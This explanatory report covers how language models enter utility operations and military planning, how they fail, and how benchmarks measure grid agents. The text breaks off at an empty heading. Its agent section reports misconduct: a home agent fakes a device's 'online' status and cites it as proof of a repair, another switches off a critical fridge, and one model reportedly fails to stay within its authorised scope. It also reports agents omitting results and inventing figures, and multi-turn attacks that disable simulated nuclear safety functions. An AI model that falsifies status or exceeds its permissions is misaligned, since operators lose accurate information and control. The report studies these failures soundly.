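# Language models in critical infrastructure and military planning: how they get in, how they fail, and why failures are hard to trace and repair

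## The systems, the models and the ways they can be joined

Large language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Power, water and gas companies use them, so far mostly for office work. Military and intelligence staffs have tried using them to sift reports and draft papers. In either setting, a wrong answer can lead to a physical act, such as opening a valve that should have stayed shut or sending a convoy down a road that the enemy holds.

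A model can get into this work in two ways. An operator or an armed force may connect it directly, by knowingly using it in its own analysis, planning or control. The model may also come by the supplier route, either inside a vendor's product or update or through code or a document that a contractor produced with a model's help, and the operator may not know about it. Attackers who use models against infrastructure are a separate danger. Infosecurity Magazine reported one such case in *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, in which intruders used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico but failed to break into its control systems.

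### How a utility runs its plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standard American reference. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and uses a fixed algorithm to calculate a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction, and the sensor measures again. These loops run continuously, with cycles lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and engineers often stack them so that one loop supplies the target for another.

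The controller is often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small industrial computer that stores instructions for timing, counting, arithmetic and feedback control. A water company may have PLCs at dozens of pumping stations many kilometres apart, connected through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A control server polls each station at a set interval (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds), logs the values, raises alarms and can send back new set points. Operators in a control room monitor the system on screens and can change a set point or take over by hand. Many field devices also have local programs that let them act without instructions from the control centre.

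A lot of this happens with no person involved, because people are too slow and too inconsistent for it, but a lot still depends on human decisions. Some monitoring systems have sensors and no actuators, so a human reads the values and decides what to do. NIST's guide still counts these systems as OT. It also lists, among the incidents that OT may suffer, inaccurate information that leads operators to take inappropriate actions. The guide is discussing sabotage there, but an unintentional error on the same screen would have the same effect, so software can cause an operator to run a pump wrongly even if it can't write to the pump's controller.

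Some processes can kill people if they go wrong, so engineers add safety functions, which are automatic or human actions meant to prevent injury or damage. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites typically have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves or breakers that brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers have traditionally kept this system physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, so that the emergency shutdown still works when those controls fail. The separation guards against common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent safeguards fail together because they share a component, a data source or a flaw. This separation has weakened in some plants, and NIST describes newer designs in which the safety system and the ordinary controls exchange data or even sit in one vendor's device.

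Failures also spread between utilities. In an example from NIST, a grid company loses the microwave link that carries its SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generator goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance causes blackouts that reach refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

Engineers describe where a device sits in an industrial network using the Purdue model, a set of layers that dates from the 1990s. The right-hand column below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies.

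| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to spot a local anomaly |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians (databases of past readings) | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
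| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents for office and engineering workflow; analysis of OT data together with business data |

Most of the AI at levels 0 to 3 is predictive machine learning of a kind that industry has used for years, such as models that estimate the chance of bearing failure from vibration readings. Language models appear at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the utility has exported from the control network. The agencies write "typically" here, so they are describing current practice, and a company could still put a language model lower down under the Purdue model. The level 3 entry on recommendations to operators doesn't specify a type of model, and a chatbot with access to the historian would fit it quite well.

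### How a military staff gets from intelligence to orders

A headquarters has its own chain from readings to actions. Intelligence officers collect and analyse reports, images and intercepts to answer the commander's questions, and planners work from those answers. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), planning starts with a directive from above. The staff frames the problem, then carries out mission analysis, working out what it has to achieve and with what forces. Next it develops several candidate plans, called courses of action. It analyses them, partly by wargaming (playing the plan through against an opponent who reacts), and compares them and their risks. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes it up as an operation plan, from which orders follow. The staff keeps revising the plan as circumstances change, so bad information can get in long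 after the commander's decision.

All this is slow, skilled work. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, an introduction to a US Army handbook on the Army's version of the sequence, Kuczynski (2023) stresses that it takes time and training, and he wants the handbook to reverse staffs' poor results in exercises. A tool that drafts a course of action in a minute would have obvious appeal. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* gives five tests for such a draft: it should be feasible, acceptable (worth the sacrifices it requires), suitable to the task, distinguishable from the alternatives, and complete. None of these tests checks whether the staff's picture of the world is accurate. A plan that depends on a bridge can pass all five if the staff's estimate lists the bridge, even if the bridge is no longer standing.

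### What a language model does when it answers

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. The input is all the text so far: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents that the system has added, and whatever part of the answer already exists. From this the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, usually like this:

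$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

In a made-up example, a model has written "The valve is" and only three continuations are possible: "open" with a score of 2, "closed" with 1 and "stuck" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. So two operators who ask the same model the same question a minute apart can get opposite answers about the valve. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different word near the start can also completely change the rest of the answer. The variation is mostly deliberate. CISA and its partners explain that engineers usually build in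 the randomness so that the same input doesn't always produce the same response.

An engineer can turn the temperature down until the software always takes the highest-scoring token. This removes most of the variation in the answers but doesn't make them more accurate, because the software will take that token every time even if it is wrong.

Nothing in the procedure above looks anything up, so a language model can produce a plausible but false statement or figure, usually called a hallucination. If someone asks for the relief pressure of a particular valve and the training text contained little or nothing about it, the most likely continuation is still a number in the right units and a sensible range, because that is what follows such questions in manuals. On the screen it looks exactly like a correct figure. A language model can be wrong about anything it is asked, whereas a predictive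 model at level 2 makes mistakes about one quantity, and engineers can compare its predictions with what the machine later did.

One common remedy is retrieval. Before the model answers, a search program finds passages that seem relevant, such as pages of the valve's manual or last week's maintenance log, and adds them to the input. The model is much more likely to give the right number when the right page is in the input. But the search may miss the page, the manual may describe an older version of the valve, and the model may still misreport what the page contains.

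The other big addition is tools. In its instructions, developers tell the model that it can request certain operations by writing them in a fixed format. Suppose an engineer asks why the pressure at a pumping station drops every night. The model outputs a request to query the historian for that station's data between midnight and six. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The next output may be a request for the maintenance log, and the one after that a draft work order or a new set point. A language model that chooses and carries out actions through software in this way is called an agent.

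The model only produces text, so what it can affect depends on what the surrounding software will execute. If the tools can only read the historian, the worst the agent can do is mislead someone, but if one of them can write a set point, the agent can move water. A careful designer therefore puts a gate in front of the risky tools, a check outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Errors can also grow in the loop, because a leak the model invents in step two becomes part of the input for steps three to ten.

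### Adviser, agent or hidden part

A model can hold one of three positions in an operation, and they fail differently.

A language model used as an adviser produces text for a person, who decides what to do, at least formally. In a utility, the text might summarize the night's alarms or suggest which pump to service. In a military headquarters, it might be an intelligence summary or a draft course of action. CISA and its partners call such systems passive and suggest that operators feed the recommendations into the site's existing change-management process. How well this works depends on whether the person can tell a bad recommendation from a good one and has time to do so.

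An agent acts through tools, and people check its actions later or not at all. The agencies urge caution with what they call active systems, which directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. They also want conventional automation or a manual procedure to fall back on when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Language models commonly take seconds to answer, which is too slow for a control loop that cycles in milliseconds but fast enough for a supervisory loop that cycles in minutes, or for a planning tool where an agent fills in unit positions and timings overnight.

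The boundary between adviser and agent is blurry. If an operator approves every recommendation, an adviser has the same effect as an agent, with a slight delay.

In the third position, the model is a hidden part of something the operator bought. CISA and its partners report that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, and they want operators to demand details from vendors. Their one concrete example of operator-facing AI is a model that predicts grid frequency, which is not a language model, so the guidance is poor evidence that language models are already in controllers. A language model can also be hidden without being in the device. A contractor may have used one to write the PLC's program or the plant's emergency procedure, and the model is no longer involved by the time the plant relies on that work. The operator would then need provenance,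 the record of where a piece of code, a document, a datum or a model came from and what changed it.

### The interviews of 2023 and the guidance of 2025

An early and fairly full discussion of these concerns appeared in December 2023 in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a study by Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The study drew on published literature and interviews with more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society. Many of the experts were sceptical about putting generative AI (the wider class of systems that produce text, images or sound) into critical infrastructure. They argued that these tools lacked the extremely high reliability that safety-critical systems need.

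Many interviewees also rated accidents and "improper adoption" (the misguided acquisition and use of AI systems) as greater threats than hostile states and lone attackers. One interviewee with experience as a developer expected accidents to cause the worst catastrophes in the long run. Part of the reasoning is that accidents are common. Janjeva and colleagues also point out that an attacker whose model writes bad malware can try again, while a defender who relies on a model with the same error rate may suffer a serious breach.

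But the study also found a consensus that people who run safety-critical plant are cautious by nature and used to many layers of safeguards, which ought to keep an unreliable tool away from anything important. One industry interviewee feared that talk of an AI race would wear that caution down. Caution also protects only the places where people know to apply it. Janjeva and colleagues' most lasting point here is probably that even if generative AI stays out of the core of infrastructure, people elsewhere in the supply chain will use it to make decisions, design documents and send emails, with effects on infrastructure that are "difficult to retrace".

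The interviews are expert opinion. The study reports what "many" thought but gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether that was thirty people or twelve, and it didn't measure how often a model fails at a control-room task. The models in question were also those of 2023, the year of GPT-4, and today's are far better. But the objection was about the gap between the reliability a system shows and what a safety function needs. A better average score narrows that gap but doesn't show how the model behaves in the emergencies the safety function exists to handle.

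British officials ranked the dangers differently. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* ranked digital threats such as cyber-attacks and fraud highest for both likelihood and impact. The officials judged that physical risks would "likely" rise (defined in the assessment as a 55 to 75% chance) as generative AI was built into more physical systems, including infrastructure. The two rankings may not conflict, since the officials looked only as far as 2025 and the Turing Institute's developer was talking about the long run. The officials also saw the non-malicious danger: inappropriate use by a large organisation could cause cascading failures, and reliance on generative AI could mean reliance on opaque supply chains that a few firms control. They left military uses out of the assessment.

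Two years later, on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published their guidance, the nearest thing to an official international position on language models in utilities. Nine agencies from seven countries signed it: CISA, the National Security Agency's AI centre and the FBI for the United States, and one agency each for Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security companies, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed.

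The agencies' central warning is in the reliability row of a table of risks. They write that AI can hallucinate and give operators false information, and that decisions based on it could lead to unsafe operating conditions, damaged equipment or halted production. They conclude that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They base this conclusion on the models' known tendency to hallucinate, and cite no trial in which a language model made safety decisions and got them wrong.

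The agencies' warning is narrower than it first looks because "safety" in this document always means functional safety, the prevention of physical harm. The warning covers a decision to shut down a reactor but not one about next month's maintenance crews. "Almost certainly" is an intelligence analyst's phrase, and it allows exceptions that "must not" would have ruled out. If an operator reads a model's summary of the alarms and then decides whether to shut down a unit, the warning doesn't literally apply, because a human made the safety decision. But the summary could still give the operator false information, which is the harm the agencies describe.

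The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary and imposes no requirements. A utility that gave a language model a safety role would be ignoring the advice of nine agencies but not breaking any rule in the guidance. It might well breach existing legal duties, though, since the guidance leaves these in place and the agencies doubt that AI systems will always meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The guidance is written for owners and operators of infrastructure and does not cover military planning.

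## Direct connection to power, water and gas operations

Power engineers already have software that can calculate the flow on every line of a grid. They spend most of their time finding the data, setting up the case, rerunning it with one thing changed, and writing up the result. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a tutorial for power engineers, argue that language models help most with these tasks.

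The best example of the demand for language models is the queue of power plants waiting to join the American grid. Engineers have to simulate how each new plant would affect the lines around it, mostly by hand. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) cites more than 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage in the queue in 2023, and average study times that had grown from 2.1 to 5.0 years. A utility short of engineers would badly want a tool that sets up those studies in a minute and drafts the report.

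Rojas and colleagues point out that a hallucinated number looks just like a correct one, so an operator has to rerun the calculation to be sure. If she has to do that every time, the tool saves her very little work.

### What is in use

Utilities have long used AI, including predictive models (for example, to forecast tomorrow's demand) and optimisers. An optimiser searches for the cheapest schedule that respects fixed limits, and for many problems the schedule it finds is provably the best. An announcement about "AI in the control room" may well refer to one of these tools.

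A language model can also be used to forecast, though it isn't obviously good at it. Rojas and colleagues used three of them to predict the output of wind turbines and compared them with a GRU, a small neural network designed for sequences. The turbines produce at most about 1,500 kilowatts, and the error reported is the average of two standard measures. Three hours ahead, the best language model had an error of 147 kilowatts and the GRU 154. At six hours, the language model's error was 244 and the GRU's 204, and at 48 hours they were 241 and 316.

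The 48-hour win is less impressive than it looks because the winning setup also received wind data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made after the event, so the model had approximate data on how the wind would blow. With the same setup, a different language model had an error of 1,105 at three hours, three times its error with a bare prompt.

Trashchenkov (2026) writes in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that power engineering still uses language models mostly to look things up and answer questions about text, and that agents that act on grid models or settings remain largely academic prototypes. This is consistent with the CISA guidance, which places language models on business networks. Neither source is a survey of utilities, so both would miss a private pilot.

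Governments are preparing for language models to be connected to more power, water and gas operations. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy released Stormbreaker, a testbed built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for evaluating language models and agents in operational technology (OT) environments (Xia, 2026, *Agreement Is Not Assurance*).

### From a question to a command

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a control-room engineer asks an assistant whether she can take line 11 out of service from noon to four tomorrow so a crew can repair it. The assistant can read the network records and the demand forecast, and call a solver, a program that does the physics calculations.

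The model first has to turn the user's request into a task that specifies the grid, the line, the hours and the checks to run. Shamseldein built an agent called Grid-Mind that studies requests to connect new plants and loads. During development, it made mistakes at this step, such as running studies with assumed values when the user had left something out and treating "data center" as a separate type of connection instead of a load. Shamseldein then added ordinary code that looks for missing fields and asks the user about them, and the agent went from handling 2 of 15 incomplete requests correctly to handling all 15.

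Next, the assistant collects data. It needs the network as it will be tomorrow, including any other lines that are already out. If it uses an old network file, it will produce a precise answer for a grid that has since changed. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of work with 300 questions in which an agent has to find evidence scattered across linked records before it can reason about it. Models' performance varied across finding the evidence, reading it, using tools, reasoning and submitting an answer, so a model that is good at one of these may still fail at another.

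The records can be wrong too. Grids carry power in three alternating currents, called phases, and a small solar installation usually connects to only one. In Xia's simulations, some agents approved unsafe requests because the records listed an installation on the wrong phase. The agents often compared the estimate with meter readings, but the phase listed for each meter came from the same faulty records.

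When the model calls the solver, it can confuse megawatts with kilowatts or one piece of equipment with another. In one of the tutorial's examples, an agent examined a standard test grid with 14 buses (junctions where lines, generators and loads meet) and reported high voltages at buses 5, 6 and 7. In the published data for that grid, these are buses 6, 7 and 8. The agent's solver, an open-source program called pandapower, numbers buses from zero, while the printed diagrams number them from one. This harms nobody on a test grid, but an engineer who checked the report against the diagram would look at the wrong equipment.

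The model can also request the wrong study. If the solver removes line 11 and finds every other line within its limits, that shows only that the grid can cope if nothing else fails. Operators normally want to know what happens if another line fails while line 11 is out, which takes many more runs. A solver may also fail to converge, meaning it never settles on an answer, and any numbers it outputs are then meaningless. Rojas and colleagues consider reporting a failed run as a valid result the most damaging error of this type.

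Even when the solver runs correctly, the model can leave results out of its report. In an example from the tutorial, a user asked two agents with access to solvers about the IEEE 39-bus system, another standard test grid. The user wanted to know whether the calculation had converged, how much power the grid lost in total, and how many megawatts were flowing on line 11. One agent, X-GridAgent, answered all three and put about 323 MW on the line. The agent built by Rojas and colleagues got the total loss right, at 43.64 MW, but didn't say whether the calculation had converged. For line 11 it reported only that the line was 67.2% loaded, and claimed that it would need more data to give the flow in megawatts, although a power-flow solver computes that number as part of the same solution. Rojas and colleagues treat the comparison as confirmation that their design works, because the bus connections,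 the path between two buses and the total loss all matched, but they don't mention the missing flow.

An explanation can be wrong even when every number in it is right. In another of the tutorial's examples, apparently on the 14-bus grid again, an agent disconnected a line, found buses 5 and 7 at 1.07 and 1.09 times their nominal voltage, and reported that the outage had caused this. But the two buses have the same voltages in the earlier example, with no line out. A program that checked the report's figures against the solver's output would have passed it. Rojas and colleagues present the run as a successful repair. An operator who believed the report would think the voltage problem ended when the line was reconnected.

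The engineer in the made-up case now sees a recommendation on her screen that line 11 can come out of service. If she approves it, she relies on text that has been through all of these steps, and human reviewers have their own weaknesses. The grid may also have changed since the study. For example, a generator that was running then may have tripped by noon.

What happens after approval depends on whether the assistant can only read and compute or also has what Rojas and colleagues call write tools, which can send a control command or a market bid. If it has no write tool, the engineer opens the breakers herself or asks someone to. If it has one, it can send the command, and it matters a great deal whether the software lets it open only the breakers she approved or any breaker on the system. Rojas and colleagues suggest gating such tools with simulation, rule checks or human confirmation.

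### Calling a solver and answering from text

Nothing forces a language model to call the solver. It can also write down a plausible answer directly.

The calculation in question is power flow: given how much power each generator feeds in and each load takes out, find the voltages at all the buses and the flows on all the lines. The active power entering the grid at bus $i$ has to satisfy

$$P_i = V_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \left( G_{ij}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) + B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j) \right)$$

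where $V$ is the size of the voltage at a bus, $\theta$ is its angle (its timing relative to the other buses), and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines. A similar equation holds for reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltages. Every bus depends on its neighbours, so nobody can solve the equations one at a time. A solver guesses all the voltages, works out how far each equation is from balancing, corrects the guess and repeats, usually a handful of times, until the errors are tiny.

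A model that answers from text either does none of this or works through a lot of arithmetic in words. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*, Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) asked three models to apply a textbook method to a grid with three buses, the smallest interesting case. The best combination of model and prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a short plain description, came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of 50 cases. When they gave that model the same problem in a structured format, its average error tripled. They concluded that none of the setups was reliable enough to serve as a solver.

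Rojas and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Each model either received the grid data as text and wrote out the solution, or could call pandapower. The standard grids are probably in the models' training data, so the researchers randomly changed the loads and generator settings 40 times per grid. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Test grid | Average error in line flow, text only | Average error in line flow, with solver | Average imbalance at a bus, text only |
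|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.3 to 5.2 MW | under 0.003 MW | 1.2 to 8.6 MW |
| 30 buses | 6.4 to 10.9 MW | under 0.003 MW | 8.6 to 12.2 MW |
| 57 buses | 31.1 to 40.6 MW | under 0.003 MW | 33.7 to 44.4 MW |
| 118 buses | 53.7 to 98.8 MW | under 0.003 MW | 60.7 to 95.2 MW |

The last column measures whether the answer is physically possible. All power that enters a bus must leave it, so if 100 MW comes in and the reported flows out add up to 60 MW, 40 MW is unaccounted for. On the largest grid, power in and power out differed by an average of 60 to 95 MW per bus in the models' answers. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three models, had the largest flow errors on that grid.

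Some of the voltages were much more accurate than the flows. On the 118-bus grid, the average voltage error was below 1% of nominal, presumably because most voltages are close to nominal, so guessing a value near nominal gives a small error. An engineer who spot-checked a few of these voltages would have been wrongly reassured about the results. On the 57-bus grid, the voltage errors were about 10% of nominal, as wide as the whole permitted band of 95% to 105%.

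Pandapower did the calculations for the "with solver" column and also supplied the correct answers, so the results are less impressive than they seem. Rojas and colleagues acknowledge this. The test shows that the models passed the numbers on accurately.

The same researchers tried scheduling electric cars at a charging site with a 50 kW limit, using 20 days of real data. When GPT-4o wrote the schedule itself, it exceeded the limit with an average peak of 77 kW and left seven and a half times as much requested energy undelivered as the optimiser did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's own schedule cost less than the optimiser's, at $63 a day against $101, but fully charged only 28% of the cars, against 71%. When the models could call the optimiser, both matched its results exactly on all 20 days. They took about 30 seconds, while the optimiser alone took less than one, so an engineer whose data is already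 in a neat file has no reason to use a language model.

A utility can give a model a solver, but the model may not use it. While developing Grid-Mind, Shamseldein asked how much load bus 14 of the 118-bus grid could take. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models he tried, answered about 127 MW without calling the capacity tool. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. A planner who trusted the model's answer could have approved a load up to 33 times the verified limit.

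Shamseldein added three defences. The instructions now forbid figures that didn't come from a tool, ordinary code detects questions about capacity and sends them straight to the solver, and another piece of code scans each answer for numbers in megawatts and attaches a warning if no analysis tool ran. When he switched off the two coded defences, DeepSeek-R1 still called the solver on all eight capacity questions, so the test couldn't show that they work. A test this small can also easily miss a rare error. A model that made this mistake one time in ten would still avoid it on all eight questions 43% of the time.

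### How well the grid agents did

Shamseldein's main test gave Grid-Mind, running on DeepSeek-V3, 50 requests about the 118-bus grid. Grid-Mind picked the right tool, or rightly picked none, in 84% of them, but in only five of the eight complete requests about a new load. Most of its failures were unnecessary questions, which waste time but endanger nobody. GPT-4o scored zero on the eight complete load requests because it kept asking for confirmation and never ran the study. The 84% score is a poor measure of danger because it counts a needless question and an invented capacity limit as equal errors. Grid-Mind also only studies connections on paper and controls nothing. The paper is a preprint by a single author with a patent application pending.

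Rojas and colleagues gave GridDebugAgent, their agent running on GPT-4o, the harder task of repairing three test grids across 39 scenarios. In most scenarios, lines were overloaded, voltages were out of range, or the solver found no solution. The agent could change generator settings, switch lines, cut demand and rerun the solver after each step. It fully repaired 17 of the 39 scenarios and cut total limit violations from 497 to 237. Its success rate fell as the grids grew, from 62% with 14 buses to 46% with 30 and 23% with 57, and a real transmission grid has thousands of buses.

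A version without the solver fixed three of the 39, but it had only one attempt at each, so the test can't show how much of the difference came from the solver and how much from repeated attempts. None of the published scores measures how much demand the agent cut, so clearing an overload by blacking out a town would count as a repair.

Grid-Agent, a 2025 system, uses one agent to plan the fix and another to test it in a sandboxed copy of the grid, so that a bad plan fails in simulation first. Comparing such systems, Rojas and colleagues rate Grid-Agent's verification as partial because it has a checking step but does not guarantee that it will stop and report failure when the check fails. They rate most of the other systems lower because those pass on the solver's output without checking it.

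Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, designed a test around the error that matters most in this work, calling a dangerous situation safe. They use the 39-bus grid and ask which pairs of lines or transformers would do the most damage if both failed at once. With 46 such branches there are 1,035 pairs. The agent may run the solver on only 80 of them, so it has to choose well, and it then submits a ranked list of up to 20. A hidden program has worked through all 1,035 and marked the worst 52 as dangerous. The central measure is

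$$\text{false-safe rate} = \frac{|D \setminus (S \cap V)|}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the set of dangerous pairs, $S$ the pairs the agent submitted and $V$ the pairs it actually checked with the solver. A dangerous pair counts against the agent if it is missing from the list, and also if it is on the list but the agent never checked it. A lucky guess earns nothing.

An agent that can submit only 20 pairs will leave out at least 32 of the 52 dangerous ones, so even a perfect performance gives a false-safe rate of about 62%. The rate is still useful for comparing agents. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that the test also uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage problems.

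They ran four language models through it alongside simple scripts. The agents differed in how many dangerous pairs they found, how much of their budget they used, whether they checked the same pair twice, whether they put inputs in the wrong format, and whether they submitted a report.

Trashchenkov reports much better scores. His benchmark has 41 kinds of task, from protection settings to forecasting, and the strongest of the three agents he tested scored close to the maximum. But the programs that check the answers are compact substitutes for real simulators. Near-perfect scores on small, clearly specified exercises are compatible with GridDebugAgent's 23% on a 57-bus grid, where the agent had to diagnose the problem itself.

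An operator also needs an agent that succeeds every time, and average scores don't show whether it does. Rojas and colleagues recommend a stricter measure, the share of scenarios in which all $k$ repeated attempts succeed. If an agent handles a scenario correctly 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, it succeeds ten times in a row with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Control room operators could easily ask the same sort of question ten times in a shift.

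All of these tests concern electricity. A water company has equivalents of most of the components, including a hydraulic simulator that calculates pressures and flows, limits on both, and pumps and valves to control. The mistakes made in getting from a question to a command should carry over, since none of them depends on what flows through the network. The scores don't carry over, because the grid tests mostly examine a single moment, whereas tanks fill and pipeline pressure builds up over hours. A pump setting that is fine at noon can empty a reservoir by evening. An agent for water or gas would have to request a simulation over time and interpret a curve, and a good score on the 118-bus grid doesn't show that it can do this.

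### Agents with permission to act

The agents above worked on simulated grids, and most of them produced studies. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave agents direct control of devices in one house. They connected simulated devices to Home Assistant, a program that runs in millions of real homes, and tested nine models on a power cut with four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. The agents had to charge the car battery beforehand, keep the important devices running during the outage and restore everything afterwards. Combining the models and warning times with 15 variations and two versions of the instructions gave 810 runs.

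DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repaired 96% of the faults that the outage left, Qwen3.8-27B repaired 94%, and GPT-5-nano repaired 20%. Qwen's result matters in practice because the model is small enough to run on a home computer with a backup battery when the internet is down.

The models' behaviour in the logs is more worrying than their scores. When a television's smart plug didn't come back after the outage, GPT-5-mini, which repaired 81% of faults on average, sent a message over the home's device network that set the plug's status to "online". It then read that status back and took it as proof that the plug worked. The instructions didn't explicitly forbid this. The false status hardly matters for a television, but any other automation that reads it now has false data, and in a plant the same action would make a dead sensor appear live on the operator's screen. In another run, gpt-oss-20b switched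 off a fridge that the system had labelled critical. GPT-5-nano mistook a disaster alert for a software fault and started to write a bug report.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also had a program rewrite the instructions automatically to improve the agents' performance. With the new instructions, six of the nine models preserved more of the battery at the expense of critical devices. The share of critical demand that Qwen met during the outage fell from 84% to 62%, but its repair rate stayed at 94%, so someone watching only the repair rate would have missed the change. A utility could unintentionally cause the same kind of shift by editing an agent's instructions.

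Nuclear plants are the extreme case. Xia cites a test in which attackers used several rounds of messages to make teams of language models in a simulated control room lose critical safety functions.

The best evidence about permissions may come from outside the energy industry. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. No utility was involved, and without a count of the violations, outsiders can't tell how frequent or serious they were. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model and knew more about it than any customer could, and it still wasn't satisfied that the model would keep to its limits. A power company that connected such a model to its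 switchgear would rely on the same kind of instructions to limit it, and would be much less able to test them.

An agent's tools limit it more firmly than its instructions do, but it can be hard to work out everything a tool allows. The home agents had more than 90 tools, and GPT-5-mini faked the plug's status with a general-purpose tool for sending messages to devices. An agent with a tool like that can also rewrite the status of every other device that accepts those messages.

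## Language models in military planning

Military planners usually can't check a language model's answer by rerunning a calculation, as a power engineer can, because no program can work out whether an attack will succeed. Software can check some parts of a plan, such as distances and fuel, but much of the rest is judgement about an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable.

Military staffs still want the help. Tadross and Jonker (2026) write in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that American operational plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They work for Scale AI, which sells planning agents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has no products to sell, thinks AI tools could let the US military reconsider the 72 hours it has allowed for decades to plan each day's air sorties.

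### A plan with a model in it

Suppose a division has to move an entire column of 300 vehicles 90 km to a river by 06:00 on Thursday. Higher headquarters has also barred the coast road, which refugees are using, and ordered the division to keep one battalion in reserve until Friday.

The staff gives the order to a language model and asks it to list the tasks, limits and deadlines. Real orders spread these over many annexes, so a ban on using a coast road, for example, may be in a traffic annex that the search program never fetched. The model can also misreport "be prepared to attack" as "attack". The text may not state the commander's intent. A researcher quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* calls communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle. COA-GPT, the Army's research testbed for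 this kind of planning, lets leaders show what they mean by drawing on a shared map.

Next the model summarises the situation. Reports about the enemy are a problem for intelligence analysts, but the model can also get the division's own forces wrong. If the input mentions the 1st and 2nd Engineer Companies, the model can easily add a "3rd Engineer Company", whether or not the division has one. A planner would find the invented company convenient because it has no other tasks and so always appears free to build the bridge.

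Then the model drafts courses of action, which must have the right timings. The vehicles set off at 01:00 and drive at 20 km/h. A model that divides distance by speed gets four and a half hours and reports that the column will arrive at 05:30, half an hour early. But 300 vehicles spaced 50 metres apart stretch over about 15 km, so the last one reaches the river 45 minutes after the first, at 06:15. The division misses its deadline even though the model's arithmetic was correct. The model can also fail to apply a constraint throughout the plan. It may list the ban on the coast road in its first answer and then, several pages later, send the column down that road because it is the shortest route.

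When a commander asks for several options, a language model will readily produce them, but the assumptions of the first plan tend to carry over into the others. For example, it may propose a fast approach from the north, a cautious one from the south and a feint in the centre, all of which cross the river at the same bridge. If the bridge is down, all three plans fail. The Marine Corps' test that options should be distinguishable is meant to catch this, but a planner who looks at the arrows on the map will see three different plans.

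In the wargame, a model can play the enemy, act as referee, or set up a conventional simulation. Setting up a simulation resembles the work of the grid agents and carries a similar risk. If the model enters the wrong number of enemy guns, the simulation's results will be precise but will describe a different battle. A model that plays the enemy may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the plan, particularly if it is the same model.

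Staffs often compare plans by scoring them. Suppose the northern plan gets 9 for speed and 4 for safety, and the southern plan gets 6 and 8. If speed counts for 60% and safety for 40%, the northern plan wins by 7.0 to 6.8. If they count equally, the southern plan wins by 7.0 to 6.5. A language model that sets the weights therefore largely determines which plan wins, and it may set different weights if someone runs it again.

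Finally, the model turns the chosen plan into orders for a dozen units. It has to update every mention of a time that changes and copy every map reference exactly. An error in the first digit of a standard six-figure reference puts a unit at least 10 km from where it should be.

Ordinary software can catch many of these errors. A program with the division's list of units would reject the 3rd Engineer Company, and a movement calculator would flag the late column. It's much harder to write a program that detects when three plans are essentially the same.

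### Planning aids, chatbots and image recognition

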